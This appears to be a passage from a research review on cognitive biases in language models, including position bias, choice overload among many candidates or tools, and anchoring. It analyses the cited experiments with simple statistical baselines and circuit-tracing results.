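With a long list, people can be more biased by position than models are. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapted a 2006 experiment in which people explored 48 unfamiliar songs. Each simulated listener had an age, a country and favourite kinds of music, and chose from 48 song titles the four whose lyrics it wanted to read. In the condition without popularity counts, 1,440 listeners for each of 13 models saw the titles in random order.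 If position had no effect, each place in the list would receive about 120 choices per model.

Most models chose almost evenly from all positions in the list. Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini modestly favoured early titles. People in the 2006 experiment favoured early positions much more strongly, probably because few of them wanted to look through all 48 songs.

The two tasks differed in that people listened to songs and decided how many to try, while the models read titles and had to choose exactly four. The models could also base their choices on the titles and their assigned tastes, not just position. Still, the result fits the view that people's preference for the top of a long list comes largely from limited attention and patience. If a model had learned that preference from human text, this task should have been a good test for it.

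### What opposite preferences rule out

Large language models probably share much of their training data, and most current ones use a causal mask. If either feature alone determined which position a model favours, models given the same task should favour the same position. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the OpenAI models favoured opposite slots when choosing tools, GPT-4.1 Nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured different positions in the web shop, and the three models Allouah and colleagues tested did not all favour the same columns. These results are evidence against either human text or the causal mask being the only cause.

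The mask or the training text could still contribute. The mask's effect depends on the rest of a model's design, which developers do not publish for most commercial models, and training text differs between companies. An explanation based on these differences would have to identify which one makes Claude Sonnet 4.6 favour the second tool, and none of these experiments does.

Reversals within a single model are more informative because the model's weights, and therefore the effects of all its training, stay the same. GPT-5.4 nano favoured the first of two identical tools, but it favoured the second option in one kind of conflict between promotional language and a numerical limit. A fixed preference for early or late items cannot produce both results, so a good explanation has to include how the model responds to the content and format of the options.

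All three of the models that Allouah and colleagues tested preferred products in the top row. This preference is the best candidate for something learned from human text. But even this preference may not be inherited in the sense used here, because shops, search engines and writers of recommendation lists often put their best items at the top. A model that has learned to expect this would be misled only in a shop that arranges its products at random.

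Fine-tuning varies between companies and between versions of a model, so it could explain why Claude and OpenAI models differ and why Gemini 2.5 Flash changed. But none of these experiments compared a base model with its fine-tuned version on the same products in both orders.

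## What happens when models face many options

Most of the shopping experiments offered agents between two and eight products, but an agent that searches a real shop or a directory of tools may receive hundreds. Models choose worse from long lists, and some researchers compare this to human choice overload. However, they have nearly always measured errors rather than putting off a choice or being unhappy with it.

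### Accuracy from 5 to 640 candidates

*Overwhelmed by Choice* (Lin, Seth and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions with one correct answer among 5 to 160 candidates. The tasks included picking the passage needed to answer a question (HotpotQA) and the diagnosis that fitted a hospital record (MIMIC). As the list of candidates grew, accuracy fell on every dataset and in all four main model families. Step-by-step reasoning, self-criticism, solved examples and comparing candidates two at a time sometimes raised accuracy, but none stopped the decline.

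The researchers then extended the MIMIC lists to 640 candidates and also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 was right 98.5% of the time with 5 candidates, 77.5% with 160, 68.0% with 320 and 49.0% with 640. The smaller open models scored 9% or less with 640.

### What noise alone would do

Any chooser who sometimes misjudges an option will make more mistakes when there are more options. Suppose a chooser judges how well each of *N* candidates fits, with a random error that follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The correct candidate really fits better than each of the others by *d*, and the chooser takes whichever looks best. Then

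accuracy = ∫ φ(x − d) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx,

where φ(*x* − *d*) is the probability density of the correct candidate's judged fit and Φ(*x*) is the probability that a given wrong candidate looks worse than *x*.

If the correct candidate's lead, *d*, is 2 standard deviations of the noise in the chooser's judgments, accuracy is 0.92 with 2 candidates, 0.79 with 5 and 0.27 with 160. Accuracy falls even though the chooser judges each candidate as well as before, because the luckiest of 159 wrong candidates looks, on average, about 2.7 standard deviations better than it is, which is more than the correct candidate's lead. This is a simple random utility model, the kind used in most research on what shops should stock, according to *Assortment optimization under the perception-adjusted Luce model* (2026).

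Lin and colleagues do not compare their results with such a baseline, but their figures allow a rough comparison. The last column below shows what the noisy chooser would score with 160 candidates if *d* were set to match each model's accuracy with 5.

| Model and task | 5 candidates | 160 candidates | Noisy chooser, 160 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, HotpotQA | 99.3% | 91.2% | about 90% |
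| Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA | 95.3% | 62.2% | about 65% |
| Phi-4-mini, HotpotQA | 88.0% | 28.7% | about 43% |
| GPT-5.4, MIMIC | 98.5% | 77.5% | about 83% |
| Phi-4-mini, MIMIC | 85.0% | 9.0% | about 37% |

Noise is enough to explain the whole decline for Qwen and nearly all of it for Llama. Phi-4-mini does much worse than noise predicts, especially on MIMIC. GPT-5.4's starting score is uncertain because it made only three mistakes in 200 questions (98.5%). A chooser with a *d* of 3.5 would score 98% with 5 candidates, 78% with 160 and 71% with 320, all close to GPT-5.4's results. With 640 candidates it would score 64%, but GPT-5.4 scored 49%.

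The noisy-chooser baseline treats all wrong candidates as equally wrong. Real lists contain both near misses and absurd answers, and adding near misses should hurt performance more. That difference could explain a small gap between a model and the baseline, but a gap of 28 points needs another explanation.

### Is the prompt simply too long?

Longer lists also make prompts longer. With 160 candidates, the average prompt was about 14,400 tokens on HotpotQA and 18,600 on MIMIC. To test whether length itself lowered accuracy, Lin and colleagues kept the candidates fixed and added up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text. On HotpotQA, average accuracy changed by about a point or less for two models and rose by 6.4 points for Phi-4-mini. On MIMIC, it fell by 2.5 to 6.5 points across models. Phi-4-mini lost 3.6 points on MIMIC with the added text, compared with 76 points when the list grew from 5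 candidates to 160.

This control has weaknesses. It added only about half as much text as the extra candidates did, and the text was a repeated note stating that it was irrelevant, which made it easy to ignore. The tasks with short candidates are better evidence. In one that used arXiv papers, 160 candidates took up only about 1,400 tokens, and accuracy still fell as the list grew. Length may matter more in the longest lists. At MIMIC's average of 116 tokens per candidate, 640 candidates take up roughly 75,000 tokens, which could explain why GPT-5.4 did worse than the noisy chooser there.

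### Why the correct answer's score falls

Lin and colleagues also measured the log-probability each model assigned to each candidate answer. As the list of candidates grew, the correct answer's score fell sharply, while the score of the highest-scoring wrong answer stayed fairly stable. They conclude that the models lose confidence in the correct answer rather than becoming more confident in a wrong one.

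The probabilities of all the answers add up to one, so extra candidates take probability from the correct answer even if its score before conversion to probabilities doesn't change. Suppose that score is 4, and the wrong answers' scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.

| Candidates | Log-probability of correct answer | Log-probability of best wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.1 | −3.1 |
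| 160 | −1.8 | −3.1 |

The correct answer's log-probability falls by 1.7 and the best wrong answer's doesn't change, which is the pattern Lin and colleagues found. Dividing the total probability among more options lowers both log-probabilities by the same amount, but the best of 159 wrong answers starts with a higher score than the best of four, which offsets the drop for the best wrong answer.

When models face more options, the correct answer seems to lose probability largely because the total is shared among more candidates. In one model, the correct answer's average probability fell from 0.88 to 0.44 as the number of candidates rose from 5 to 160, while the best wrong answer's rose from 0.11 to 0.22. The other candidates' combined probability must have risen from about 0.01 to 0.34, which accounts for about three-quarters of the correct answer's loss. To detect a real loss of judgement,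 researchers could add options and track the ratio between the probabilities of the correct answer and one particular wrong answer, since sharing the total leaves that ratio unchanged.

### A preference for the front of the list

The models favored options near the start of the list, which noise cannot explain. The correct answers were spread evenly over the list, so a noisy chooser that ignored position would pick from each fifth about 20% of the time. With 160 MIMIC candidates, Llama-3.1-8B picked from the first fifth 81% of the time, Phi-4-mini 69% and Qwen3-30B 46%. This preference alone limits Llama's accuracy to 39%, because it can be right on at most the 20% of questions whose answer is in the first fifth, plus the 19% on which it picks from the rest of the list.

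The preference for early candidates remained when Lin and colleagues numbered the candidates in reverse, so it is not a preference for low numbers. They also took lists of 80 HotpotQA candidates without the correct answer, found the candidate that Llama scored highest, and inserted the correct answer at different points. The later they inserted it, the lower its probability and the more often Llama still chose the candidate it had scored highest before. Some stronger models recovered slightly when the correct answer was near the end.

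The number of candidates did not change in this test, so neither noise nor the shared total explains the result. Lin and colleagues describe early preferences as hard to overturn. That suggests the model forms a preference while reading and then keeps it, but Llama answered only once, after receiving the whole list. A model that gave less weight to later candidates would produce the same result.

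The models do not just pick whichever candidate receives the most attention. With 80 HotpotQA candidates, Llama spread its attention fairly evenly over the list and Phi-4-mini gave more to later candidates, yet both mostly chose from the front. The causal mask could still contribute to this preference, because measuring the attention to each candidate does not capture the indirect influence of early tokens. Lin and colleagues did not test a model without a causal mask or compare base models with their fine-tuned versions. The preference for early options also does not appear in every long list, since most of Hashemi and colleagues' simulated listeners chose almost evenly from 48 song titles.

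### Splitting and shuffling the list

Lin and colleagues tried two remedies. One splits the list into small groups, has the model pick a winner from each, and repeats this with the winners until one is left. The other shuffles the list several times, collects the model's answers and has it choose among them. On HotpotQA with 160 candidates, Llama's accuracy rose from 57.5% to 71.0% with splitting and 76.5% with shuffling. However, the paper also reports that shuffling averaged 54.4% over five random seeds with the same model, task and list length. That is below the original 57.5%, so the benefit of shuffling is uncertain.

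The noisy chooser can benefit from splitting too. With a *d* of 3, close to Llama's on HotpotQA, it scores 62% when it picks from all 160 candidates at once. If it picks from groups of five and judges the candidates afresh in each round, it scores about 84%, because the correct answer is never compared with more than four others at once. Splitting would not help if the chooser made the same error about each candidate in every round, since the candidate it rated highest would still win. Llama's improvement therefore suggests that its errors depend partly on which other candidates are in the list, or on their order.

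### Choosing tools from a long list

Agents often have to choose among tools. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (Li, 2026) tested a similar choice among "skills", which are named sets of instructions for tasks such as adding numbers. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had to name the skill that matched a request. They were right more than 90% of the time with up to 20 skills, but only about 20% of the time with 200. This drop is far steeper than noise would cause, since a noisy chooser that scored 95% with 20 options would still score about 80% with 200.

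Similarity between skills is the most likely reason for the drop in accuracy. Li's full library had 40 categories with five skills in each. A random selection of 20 skills usually contains none of the other four in the right skill's category, while the full library contains all of them. A model that always found the right category and then guessed among its five skills would score 20% with the full library of 200. Guessing doesn't fully explain the results, because the same strategy would score 83% with 20 skills, and both models did better than that.

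A second experiment supports this account. With 20 clearly different skills, both models chose the right one every time. When 10 of the 20 were close competitors of the other 10, such as a skill for averages next to one for sums, accuracy fell by 18 to 30 points. Prompt length mattered much less. Li added instructions of about 30, 100 or 300 tokens to every skill and found no consistent difference, even though with 150 skills the shortest instructions add about 4,500 tokens and the longest 45,000.

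Li compares the decline to the limits of human working memory and calls it a phase transition, meaning that accuracy holds until the number of options reaches a critical point and then drops sharply. But the curve Li fitted to the results is smooth, and confusion between similar options explains the errors without any fixed capacity. *ToolMATH* (2026) is better designed to separate these explanations, because it independently varies the number of unnecessary tools and their similarity to the right ones.

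Results with real tools vary widely. *LongFuncEval* (2025) found that performance dropped by 7% to 85% as the number of tools grew. In *Try, Check and Retry* (2026), even a model with a million-token context window did much worse with an extended list of tools. By contrast, an agent in *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) completed 90% of its tasks with either 42 or 200 tools in the prompt, and failed with 2,000 only because that many did not fit. That test had just ten tasks, so it could easily have missed a moderate decline.

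Shorter lists may leave out the right tool. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 by having it choose one tool from a list that a search system had picked from a directory of 370. When the right tool was on the list, Claude chose it 93.1% of the time from lists averaging 2.2 tools and 87.1% of the time from lists of five. But the shorter lists included the right tool for only 76.9% of requests, compared with 84.2% for the longer ones. Across all requests, Claude chose the right tool slightly more often with the longer lists (73.3%) than with the shorter ones (71.7%).

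Claude's accuracy also differed between the short lists and the lists of five partly because the requests differed. When the search system ranked the right tool first, Claude chose it 96.2% of the time from the short lists and 94.9% of the time from the lists of five. When the search system ranked the right tool lower, the short lists often left it out, so these harder requests counted less in the short-list average.

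*The 99% Success Paradox* (Repantis, Singh and colleagues, 2026) also argues for short lists, using a calculation about an agent with 58 tools, about four of which suit any given task. If the agent sees all 58, the search system has done no better than chance, since a random list of that length would also include a suitable tool. This is a fair criticism of the search system, but it does not show whether the model can pick the right tool from the 58. The paper tested models only on documents. When the number retrieved rose from 10 to 100, a model's accuracy at sorting questions into topics fell from 66% to 50% with one search system and from 68% to 58% with another, on 50 questions each.

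### Do models put off choosing?

The kind of choice overload reported in people remains largely untested in models. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) uses "choice paralysis" to describe a model solving fewer problems with 500 tools than with 100, but it does not measure whether the model declined to choose.

Bansal and colleagues found what they call a paradox of choice in their simulated market. When a search returned 100 businesses instead of 3, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but did no better.

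The benefit is the value of a suitable purchase minus its price, so it falls if an agent buys the wrong thing, pays too much or buys nothing. Only buying nothing could be deferral, but the totals combine all three outcomes. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents with more results talk to more unsuitable businesses, receive poor offers early and accept them, which would be choosing too soon rather than deferring.

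Agents usually choose a product even when they don't have to. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), simulated customers could leave without a product but added one to the cart in 76 of 80 sessions. The experiment did not vary the number of products.

However, unnecessary options can stop models from answering. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) tested six models on questions they could answer from their own knowledge. Adding one irrelevant tool cut the share they answered from 98.2% to 63.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of trials. This is the closest result to deferral in these studies, but it involved adding one irrelevant tool rather than a long list of options. The models may have treated the tool as a sign that they should handle only the requests it was made for.

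Defaults have received more attention. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) used a game in which players choose a basket of prizes and can pay to see what is inside. In some rounds, one basket was labelled as the default. People chose that basket 88% of the time, compared with 51% when it had no label. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini chose the labelled basket almost every time. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) found similar behaviour in agents that operate a screen. These agents kept a preselected product about 92% of the time without reasoning and 86% with extensive reasoning.

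Only the basket game varied the number of options, with two or five baskets. Both people and models chose the default more often in the simpler games, the opposite of what choice overload predicts. This is weak evidence against overload, because random choice would also pick the default more often from two baskets than from five. Models that almost always take the default also had little room to show an increase. A useful test would need a default that models usually decline when there are few options.

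No comparable experiment has measured models' satisfaction. *Decisions with ChatGPT*, a study of choice overload, had human participants, who tended to respond well to 60 recommendations from the chatbot. Models' ratings of their own satisfaction could simply repeat descriptions of choice overload from their training data. In *Could you be wrong* (2025), a researcher asked ChatGPT to describe the "too much choice effect", and it listed decision paralysis, lower satisfaction and regret.

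## Anchoring in models: bias, learned script or reasonable use of a hint

Anchoring experiments are as famous as those on choice overload, so a model whose estimate moves towards a number in the prompt may have recognised the experiment and be reproducing the published result. It may instead have a decision bias or be using the number as a hint, which is sensible when it has little other information. The anchoring score can be the same in all three cases.

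### How strongly models anchor

In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on 100 questions written with help from the model DeepSeek-R1 and selected and checked by people. Sixty questions followed the standard procedure from studies of people. The model first said whether, for example, Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords (the anchor), and then estimated the number. The researchers asked each question 100 times with a high anchor and 100 times with a low one. They counted a question as anchored if the two sets of estimates differed significantly and the anchoring index (the gap between the estimates divided by the gap between the anchors) was above 0.4.

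The other 40 questions, such as one about the weight of a pelican, each followed an irrelevant sentence like "The slot machine stopped on 114". A question counted as anchored if the sentence changed the answers significantly and by more than 20% on average.

The share of anchored questions ranged from 22% for Qwen3-235B to 60.5% for the much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B. Irrelevant numbers had much less effect on the large models, anchoring 5% of questions for Qwen3-235B and 12.8% for GPT-4o, compared with 67.5% for Llama-3.2-1B.

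Both tests could overstate anchoring. The first ignores the sign of the index, so a model whose estimates moved away from the anchors could also count as anchored. The second has no control sentence without a number. If a sentence about a slot machine changes a small model's estimate of a pelican's weight even without a number in it, the change would still count as anchoring.

Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, kept the sign and compared only high anchors with low ones. The six models were small and old, among them GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B, and none was tuned as an assistant. The prompts copied the wheel-of-fortune experiment but asked about other groups, such as the percentage of United Nations members that are Asian countries. The original question about African countries did not count towards the totals, because the models might have memorised it. Instead of collecting answers,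 Valencia-Clavijo calculated the probability *p* of each answer *i* from 0% to 100%, and from these the expected answer,

expected answer = Σ i × pᵢ.

Changing the anchor from 10 to 65 shifted answers by a median of 7.17 percentage points across the models. Dividing that shift by the 55 points between the anchors gives an index of 0.13, compared with 0.36 in the human experiment. The comparison is loose because people answered one question and the models answered five different ones.

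A rise in the expected answer also does not show that the model adjusted its estimate. Suppose a model repeats the anchor with probability *c* and otherwise ignores it. The expected answers then differ by 55*c*, so repeating the anchor 13% of the time would produce the whole effect. To tell copying from adjustment, researchers would have to check whether answers near the anchor, such as 60% and 70%, also became more probable.

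The amount of anchoring a study finds can depend heavily on its set-up. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) combined nine models, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, producing 2,430 tests that a researcher could defend. The anchoring index ranged from below 0, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. Chance alone would produce some extreme values among so many tests, so the range probably overstates how much the choices matter. Still, a single anchoring figure for "language models" is hard to interpret without knowing the set-up that produced it.

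### Does reasoning help?

Of the models Huang and colleagues tested, the two reasoning models had the lowest shares of anchored questions, 22% and 25%, but GPT-4o's share was only slightly higher, at 27.3%. The researchers also tried several remedies on two smaller models. The most effective was a prompt that made the model set out a standard for judging the question before answering it. This reduced the share from 34.7% to 24.7% for Llama-3.1-8B but left Qwen2.5-7B's share at about 40%.

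Kraishan found no such benefit in the management scenarios, where anchors shifted the average answer by 16% of the scale's length. Asking the models to restate every number in the prompt reduced the shift in all five anchoring scenarios, but by an average of only 1.5% of the scale's length, and the reduction was just short of statistical significance.

The type of question may explain the disagreement. Reasoning can help a model recall or work out a fact, such as a pelican's weight. It may help less when a manager must decide what share of a budget to allocate, because no fact settles the answer. Model size may also explain the disagreement, since Huang and colleagues' reasoning models were much larger than most of the others and may have learned more facts in training.

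### Following a slot-machine number through the network

Owusu and colleagues included the control that the pelican test lacked. They turned 100 questions from the human anchoring dataset into multiple-choice questions with nine numerical options, including the correct answer, a low anchor and a high anchor. Each anchored prompt began with a sentence about a slot machine that had stopped on one of the anchors. The control prompt used the same sentence but replaced the number with a string of X's of equal token length, so neither the sentence nor its length could explain a difference. They averaged the behavioural results over 20 random orders of the options to keep out position bias.

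The table shows how far the expected answer moved relative to the control, as a percentage of the range of options, and how often it moved towards the anchor.

| Model | Shift, low anchor | Shift, high anchor | Moved as expected, low | Moved as expected, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | −11.2% | +13.4% | 98% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, tuned | −14.1% | +20.2% | 75% | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | −3.5% | +4.2% | 98% | 87% |
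| Llama-3.1-8B, tuned | −6.3% | +2.3% | 92% | 65% |

Both base models showed anchoring, so the effect does not require fine-tuning. Fine-tuning increased three of the four average shifts, but not Llama's response to high anchors. The tuned models also moved in the expected direction on fewer questions. Greater decisiveness could explain the larger shifts, but it does not obviously explain why more shifts were in the wrong direction.

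If the options run from the low anchor to the high one, the sum of the two shifts is roughly an anchoring index. This sum is 0.25 for base Qwen and 0.34 for tuned Qwen, but only 0.08 and 0.09 for the two versions of Llama. Format also matters, as tuned Qwen moved in the expected direction for both anchors on 66% of questions with nine options but only 2% with two.

The researchers then looked for the parts of the network that carry the effect. They needed one number to trace, and chose the logit difference,

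m = score of the correct option − score of the anchor option,

where the scores are those the model computes before converting them to probabilities. The ratio between the two options' probabilities is e^m. In base Qwen, the high anchor lowered *m* by 2.29 on average, which divides the correct option's advantage over the anchor option by about 10. In base Llama, *m* fell by only 0.31, which divides it by about 1.4.

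To trace the change, they treated the network as a graph. Its nodes are components such as attention heads, and its edges are the connections that carry information from one component to another. The procedure had three steps:

1. Run the control prompt and the anchored prompt, and record the activity in every edge.
2. Estimate how much each edge contributes to the fall in *m*, and rank the edges.
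3. Keep the top-ranked edges at their control values, give all the others their anchored values, and measure how much of the lost *m* returns.

For example, *m* might be 3 in the control run and 1 in the anchored run. If keeping some edges at their control values raises *m* to 2.5, those edges recover 75% of the difference. Keeping 5% of edges recovered 92% of the difference for low anchors in base Qwen and 68% in base Llama. The same number of randomly chosen edges recovered almost nothing.

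The models used much the same connections for low and high anchors. In each model, about two-thirds of the top 5% of edges for low anchors were also in the top 5% for high anchors. In Llama, the important edges started mostly in the earlier layers, whereas in Qwen they started in the middle and later ones.

Fine-tuning kept this broad location but changed which edges mattered most. The base and tuned versions of a model shared about two-thirds of their top edges, but one version's edges did not always work in the other. In base Qwen with low anchors, the model's own top 5% of edges recovered 92% of the difference, while tuned Qwen's top edges recovered only 29%. Transfer was usually better for high anchors, and it was good in every case when the researchers averaged over larger sets of edges. Tuning therefore seems to have changed the importance of existing pathways rather than built new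 ones.

These are pathways for the logit difference, which is not quite the same as anchoring. For high anchors, the fall in *m* correlated well with the movement of the expected answer in the base models (0.73 and 0.75), but only weakly in tuned Llama (0.18). The anchor was also one of the options, so a pathway that simply favours a repeated number would look like an anchoring pathway.

Huang and colleagues located the effect earlier in the network, but they examined only ten questions on tuned Llama-3.1-8B. They disrupted the model's activity, restored it one token and one layer at a time, and checked which restorations brought the original answer back. Restoring the anchor's tokens mattered only before the middle layers, so they concluded that anchoring is shallow. The Llama results from the two studies agree, but Qwen's pathways come later, so the effect is not early in every model. An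 early effect at the anchor's tokens also need not mean crude processing, because restoring those tokens makes little difference once attention has copied the number's information to later ones.

These findings don't establish where anchoring comes from. Attention has to carry the number to the answer whether the model learned to use it from biased people, from sensible ones or from neither. Anchoring's early appearance in base models is evidence that fine-tuning isn't the only cause, but it doesn't separate the effect of the training text from that of the architecture, since both were already in place.

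### What changes when the experiment has a name

A model can reproduce a famous result only if it has some cue to which experiment it is in. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tested this with a benchmark called PsyAgentBench. Some prompts named the experiment, for example by stating that the model was in a study of anchoring bias, while others presented the same task as routine work. Both kinds of prompt used either textbook content or invented content with the same structure, such as the price of a made-up commodity. The main model was gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

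The benchmark covered five effects. In Asch's conformity experiment, people judge the length of a line after several actors have all given the same wrong answer, and about a third go along with the group. The sunk cost effect is a tendency to continue a failing project because of money already spent on it. In minimal-group experiments, people divide points between groups formed on a trivial basis and tend to favour their own. The other two effects were anchoring and framing. These are the results for gpt-oss-120B without an assigned personality:

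| Measure | Textbook, hidden | Textbook, named | Invented, hidden | Invented, named | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 39.2% | about 37% |
| Anchoring index | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 1.01 | about 0.49 |
| Framing effect | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.79 | about 0.50 |
| Sunk cost effect | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | about 0.35 |
| Refusal to divide points between groups | 14.4% | 23.8% | 19.4% | 10.0% | – |

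Conformity looks most like a learned script. Gpt-oss-120B ignored the group unless the prompt named the experiment, and then it followed the group far more often than people do. In some answers it gave the correct length and then went with the group anyway, so it had not misjudged the lines. A model that had learned how often people conform should have conformed about a third of the time. Gpt-oss-120B seems instead to have followed the experiment's headline result, that people conform. The name "conformity experiment" may also have worked as an instruction, since it suggests that participants are supposed to conform.

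Naming the experiment had almost no effect on two Llama models, which conformed in less than 1% of trials in every condition. When the prompt named the experiment and also described the model as warm, cooperative and fond of group harmony, Llama 3.3 70B conformed in 46.2% of textbook trials but only 3.8% of invented ones. This large difference suggests that it relied on its memory of the textbook version. Given the same description, gpt-oss-120B conformed in 96.7% of textbook trials and 85.8% of invented ones, which fits a more general habit of following the group when told what the experiment is.

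The framing effect also appeared only when the prompt named it, but it was larger with invented content (0.79) than with the textbook problem (0.62). A statistic memorised from the textbook problem cannot explain that difference. The model may have learned that people tend to avoid risk when choices concern gains and accept it when they concern losses, and applied this to new material. However, Bose used only one scenario of each kind, so the difference could come from the particular stories.

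The famous sunk cost effect did not appear, which suggests that naming an experiment is not enough to make a model reproduce its result. However, the prompts stated that the project had poor prospects and that stopping would be cheaper, which may have made any answer other than stopping unlikely.

In the minimal-group task, the model often refused to answer. Naming the study made refusals more common for groups based on real painters and less common for invented groups formed by a coin toss. When the prompt named the study and the model answered, it favoured its own group modestly, with scores of about 0.13 to 0.25 unless the prompt described it as sceptical. Refusal rates differed between conditions, so the remaining answers cannot be compared fairly.

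Two other experiments did not transfer usefully to models. In the first, on returning favours, a model given an agreeable personality always complied and one given a sceptical personality almost never did, whether or not it had received a favour. The second involved estimating how many people share one's opinion, but the "population" was repeated answers from a single model, which are much more alike than answers from different people.

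Anchoring has a different pattern from all of these. It depended on the content of the question and hardly at all on whether the experiment was named. If the model were acting out the famous result, it should have anchored most on the named textbook questions, but its median index there was exactly 0. With invented quantities, the index ranged from 0.90 to 1.01 across all the personality and naming conditions, so the model more or less returned the anchor. The model knew the answers to the textbook questions, so memorisation seems to have hidden anchoring rather than caused it. A benchmark built from well-known facts could therefore miss anchoring in a model that follows almost any number when it does not know the answer.

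All these results except those on conformity come from one model at one temperature. Bose also did not test mislabeled tasks, such as a conformity task called an anchoring study. Testing if that label produces anchoring or removes conformity would show whether the model responds to the task's name or its structure.

### When a hint deserves weight

An index near 1 may not show an extreme bias, even though it is about twice the human figure. As Bose points out, the anchor was the only information the model had about an invented quantity, so using it as the estimate may have been reasonable. Someone who asks whether a made-up commodity costs more or less than $40 has probably not picked the number at random.

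Bayesian statistics shows how much weight such a hint deserves. Suppose someone has to guess the year in which a town received its charter. Their own best guess is 1500, with an uncertainty (standard deviation) of σ years. A hint then suggests 1600, and hints of this kind are typically wrong by τ years. If both errors follow normal distributions and are independent, the best estimate is

estimate = (1 − w) × 1500 + w × 1600, where w = σ² / (σ² + τ²).

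With τ equal to 30 years, the result depends on how much the person already knows:

| Uncertainty before the hint (σ) | Weight on the hint (w) | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 years | 0.99 | 1599 |
| 30 years | 0.50 | 1550 |
| 3 years | 0.01 | 1501 |

Moving the hint by 100 years moves the best estimate by 100*w* years, so *w* is also the anchoring index. A rational person would have an index near 1 for an unknown town and near 0 for a familiar one, and so does gpt-oss-120B. The human index of about 0.49 would be rational for people whose own knowledge is about as uncertain as the hint.

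In 3% to 4% of trials with invented quantities, the model also rejected an implausibly small anchor and gave an estimate many orders of magnitude above it. Its estimates must have drawn on some information about what was plausible, even for things that do not exist, as the rational account predicts.

The same reasoning applies to the results of Huang and colleagues, who chose questions whose answers the models were unlikely to know. Most of the questions asked for a comparison with a number that could pass for a hint. A high index under those conditions is weak evidence of bias.

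The results of one of their remedies fit the rational account less well. They gave the two smaller models background knowledge meant to help, which should have reduced the anchor's effect. The share of anchored questions stayed at 40% for Qwen2.5-7B and rose from 34.7% to 50.5% for Llama-3.1-8B. Perhaps the added text was less helpful than intended or contained distracting numbers.

An anchor's pull can shrink as a model's knowledge grows even if the model is not weighing evidence. Suppose that mentioning a number automatically adds 1 to the score of the matching answer, however irrelevant the number is. If the model was undecided between that answer and one other, the probability of the matching answer rises from 50% to 73%. If the other answer was ahead by 5, it rises only from 0.7% to 1.8%. A fixed push therefore has a large effect on unknown quantities and almost none on known facts.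 Owusu and colleagues cite earlier work by Owusu and Feldman that is consistent with this, in which models resisted anchors when they were confident and followed them when they were unsure, whether or not they were right. However, the rational account predicts the same pattern for any number that could be a hint.

Bose's results cannot distinguish between the two accounts. Adding only questions of medium difficulty for the model would not help, because both accounts predict a medium-sized anchoring effect on those questions.

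### Why a random number is the cleaner test

A number from a slot machine carries no information about a town's charter. In the formula, the hint's error τ is then enormous, so *w* falls to 0 whatever the value of σ. A rational reader who knows that the number is random should ignore it even when they know nothing about the town. If anchoring is an automatic push, they will still move towards the number, most of all when they know nothing. Any consistent movement towards a number known to be random is therefore a bias, and we can identify it without measuring how much the model knew.

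On this test, the small models are biased. Answers from each of Owusu and colleagues' four models moved towards the slot-machine number on average, and the matched control rules out the sentence itself as the cause. Valencia-Clavijo's models were also given a number from a wheel, but they were then asked whether the true figure was higher or lower, which could make the number seem relevant.

One objection is that a model may treat the number as relevant. Users rarely mention a slot machine for no reason, and in the multiple-choice test the machine's number was also one of the nine options, so a reader might suspect a connection. Stating in the prompt that the number was random and unrelated to the question would weaken this objection, as would using numbers that are not among the options.

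The evidence suggests that larger models make reasonable use of the hint. GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B were anchored on about a third of the questions that asked for a comparison, but on only 13% and 5%, respectively, of those with an irrelevant number. The two tests used different thresholds, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but a model that discounts irrelevant numbers should show a gap in this direction. Llama-3.2-1B showed the opposite pattern and was anchored on 48% of the comparison questions and 67.5% of those with an irrelevant number.

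The small models' response to random numbers is also hard to explain as inheritance, because merely seeing a number hardly affects people's estimates. If the models had copied human anchoring closely, the slot machine should have had little influence on them. They may instead have learned from human writing, without copying a human bias, that a number mentioned once is likely to matter again, as it usually does in a news report, a contract or a maths problem.

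## Experiments that could separate the explanations

A model can match people's average choices while following a different rule, so a matching average is weak evidence of where the model's bias came from. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025) compared people with two small models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each participant and model chose between the same two options 100 times and saw the results of both after each choice. In one task, option A always gave 0 points, while option B gave 1 point 90% of the time and lost 10 points the rest of the time. B loses 0.1 points per choice on average, but people chose it 71% of the time, as if the rare loss hardly counted. The models chose it 74% to 90% of the time, depending on the model and how it received the history.

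At least two rules could produce this result. A chooser that considers only the last outcome picks B after every gain, which is 90% of the time. A chooser that recalls three earlier outcomes at random picks B when none of them is the loss, which is 0.9³ = 73% of the time. Both neglect the rare event, and an experiment can distinguish them only by tracking their choices from one trial to the next.

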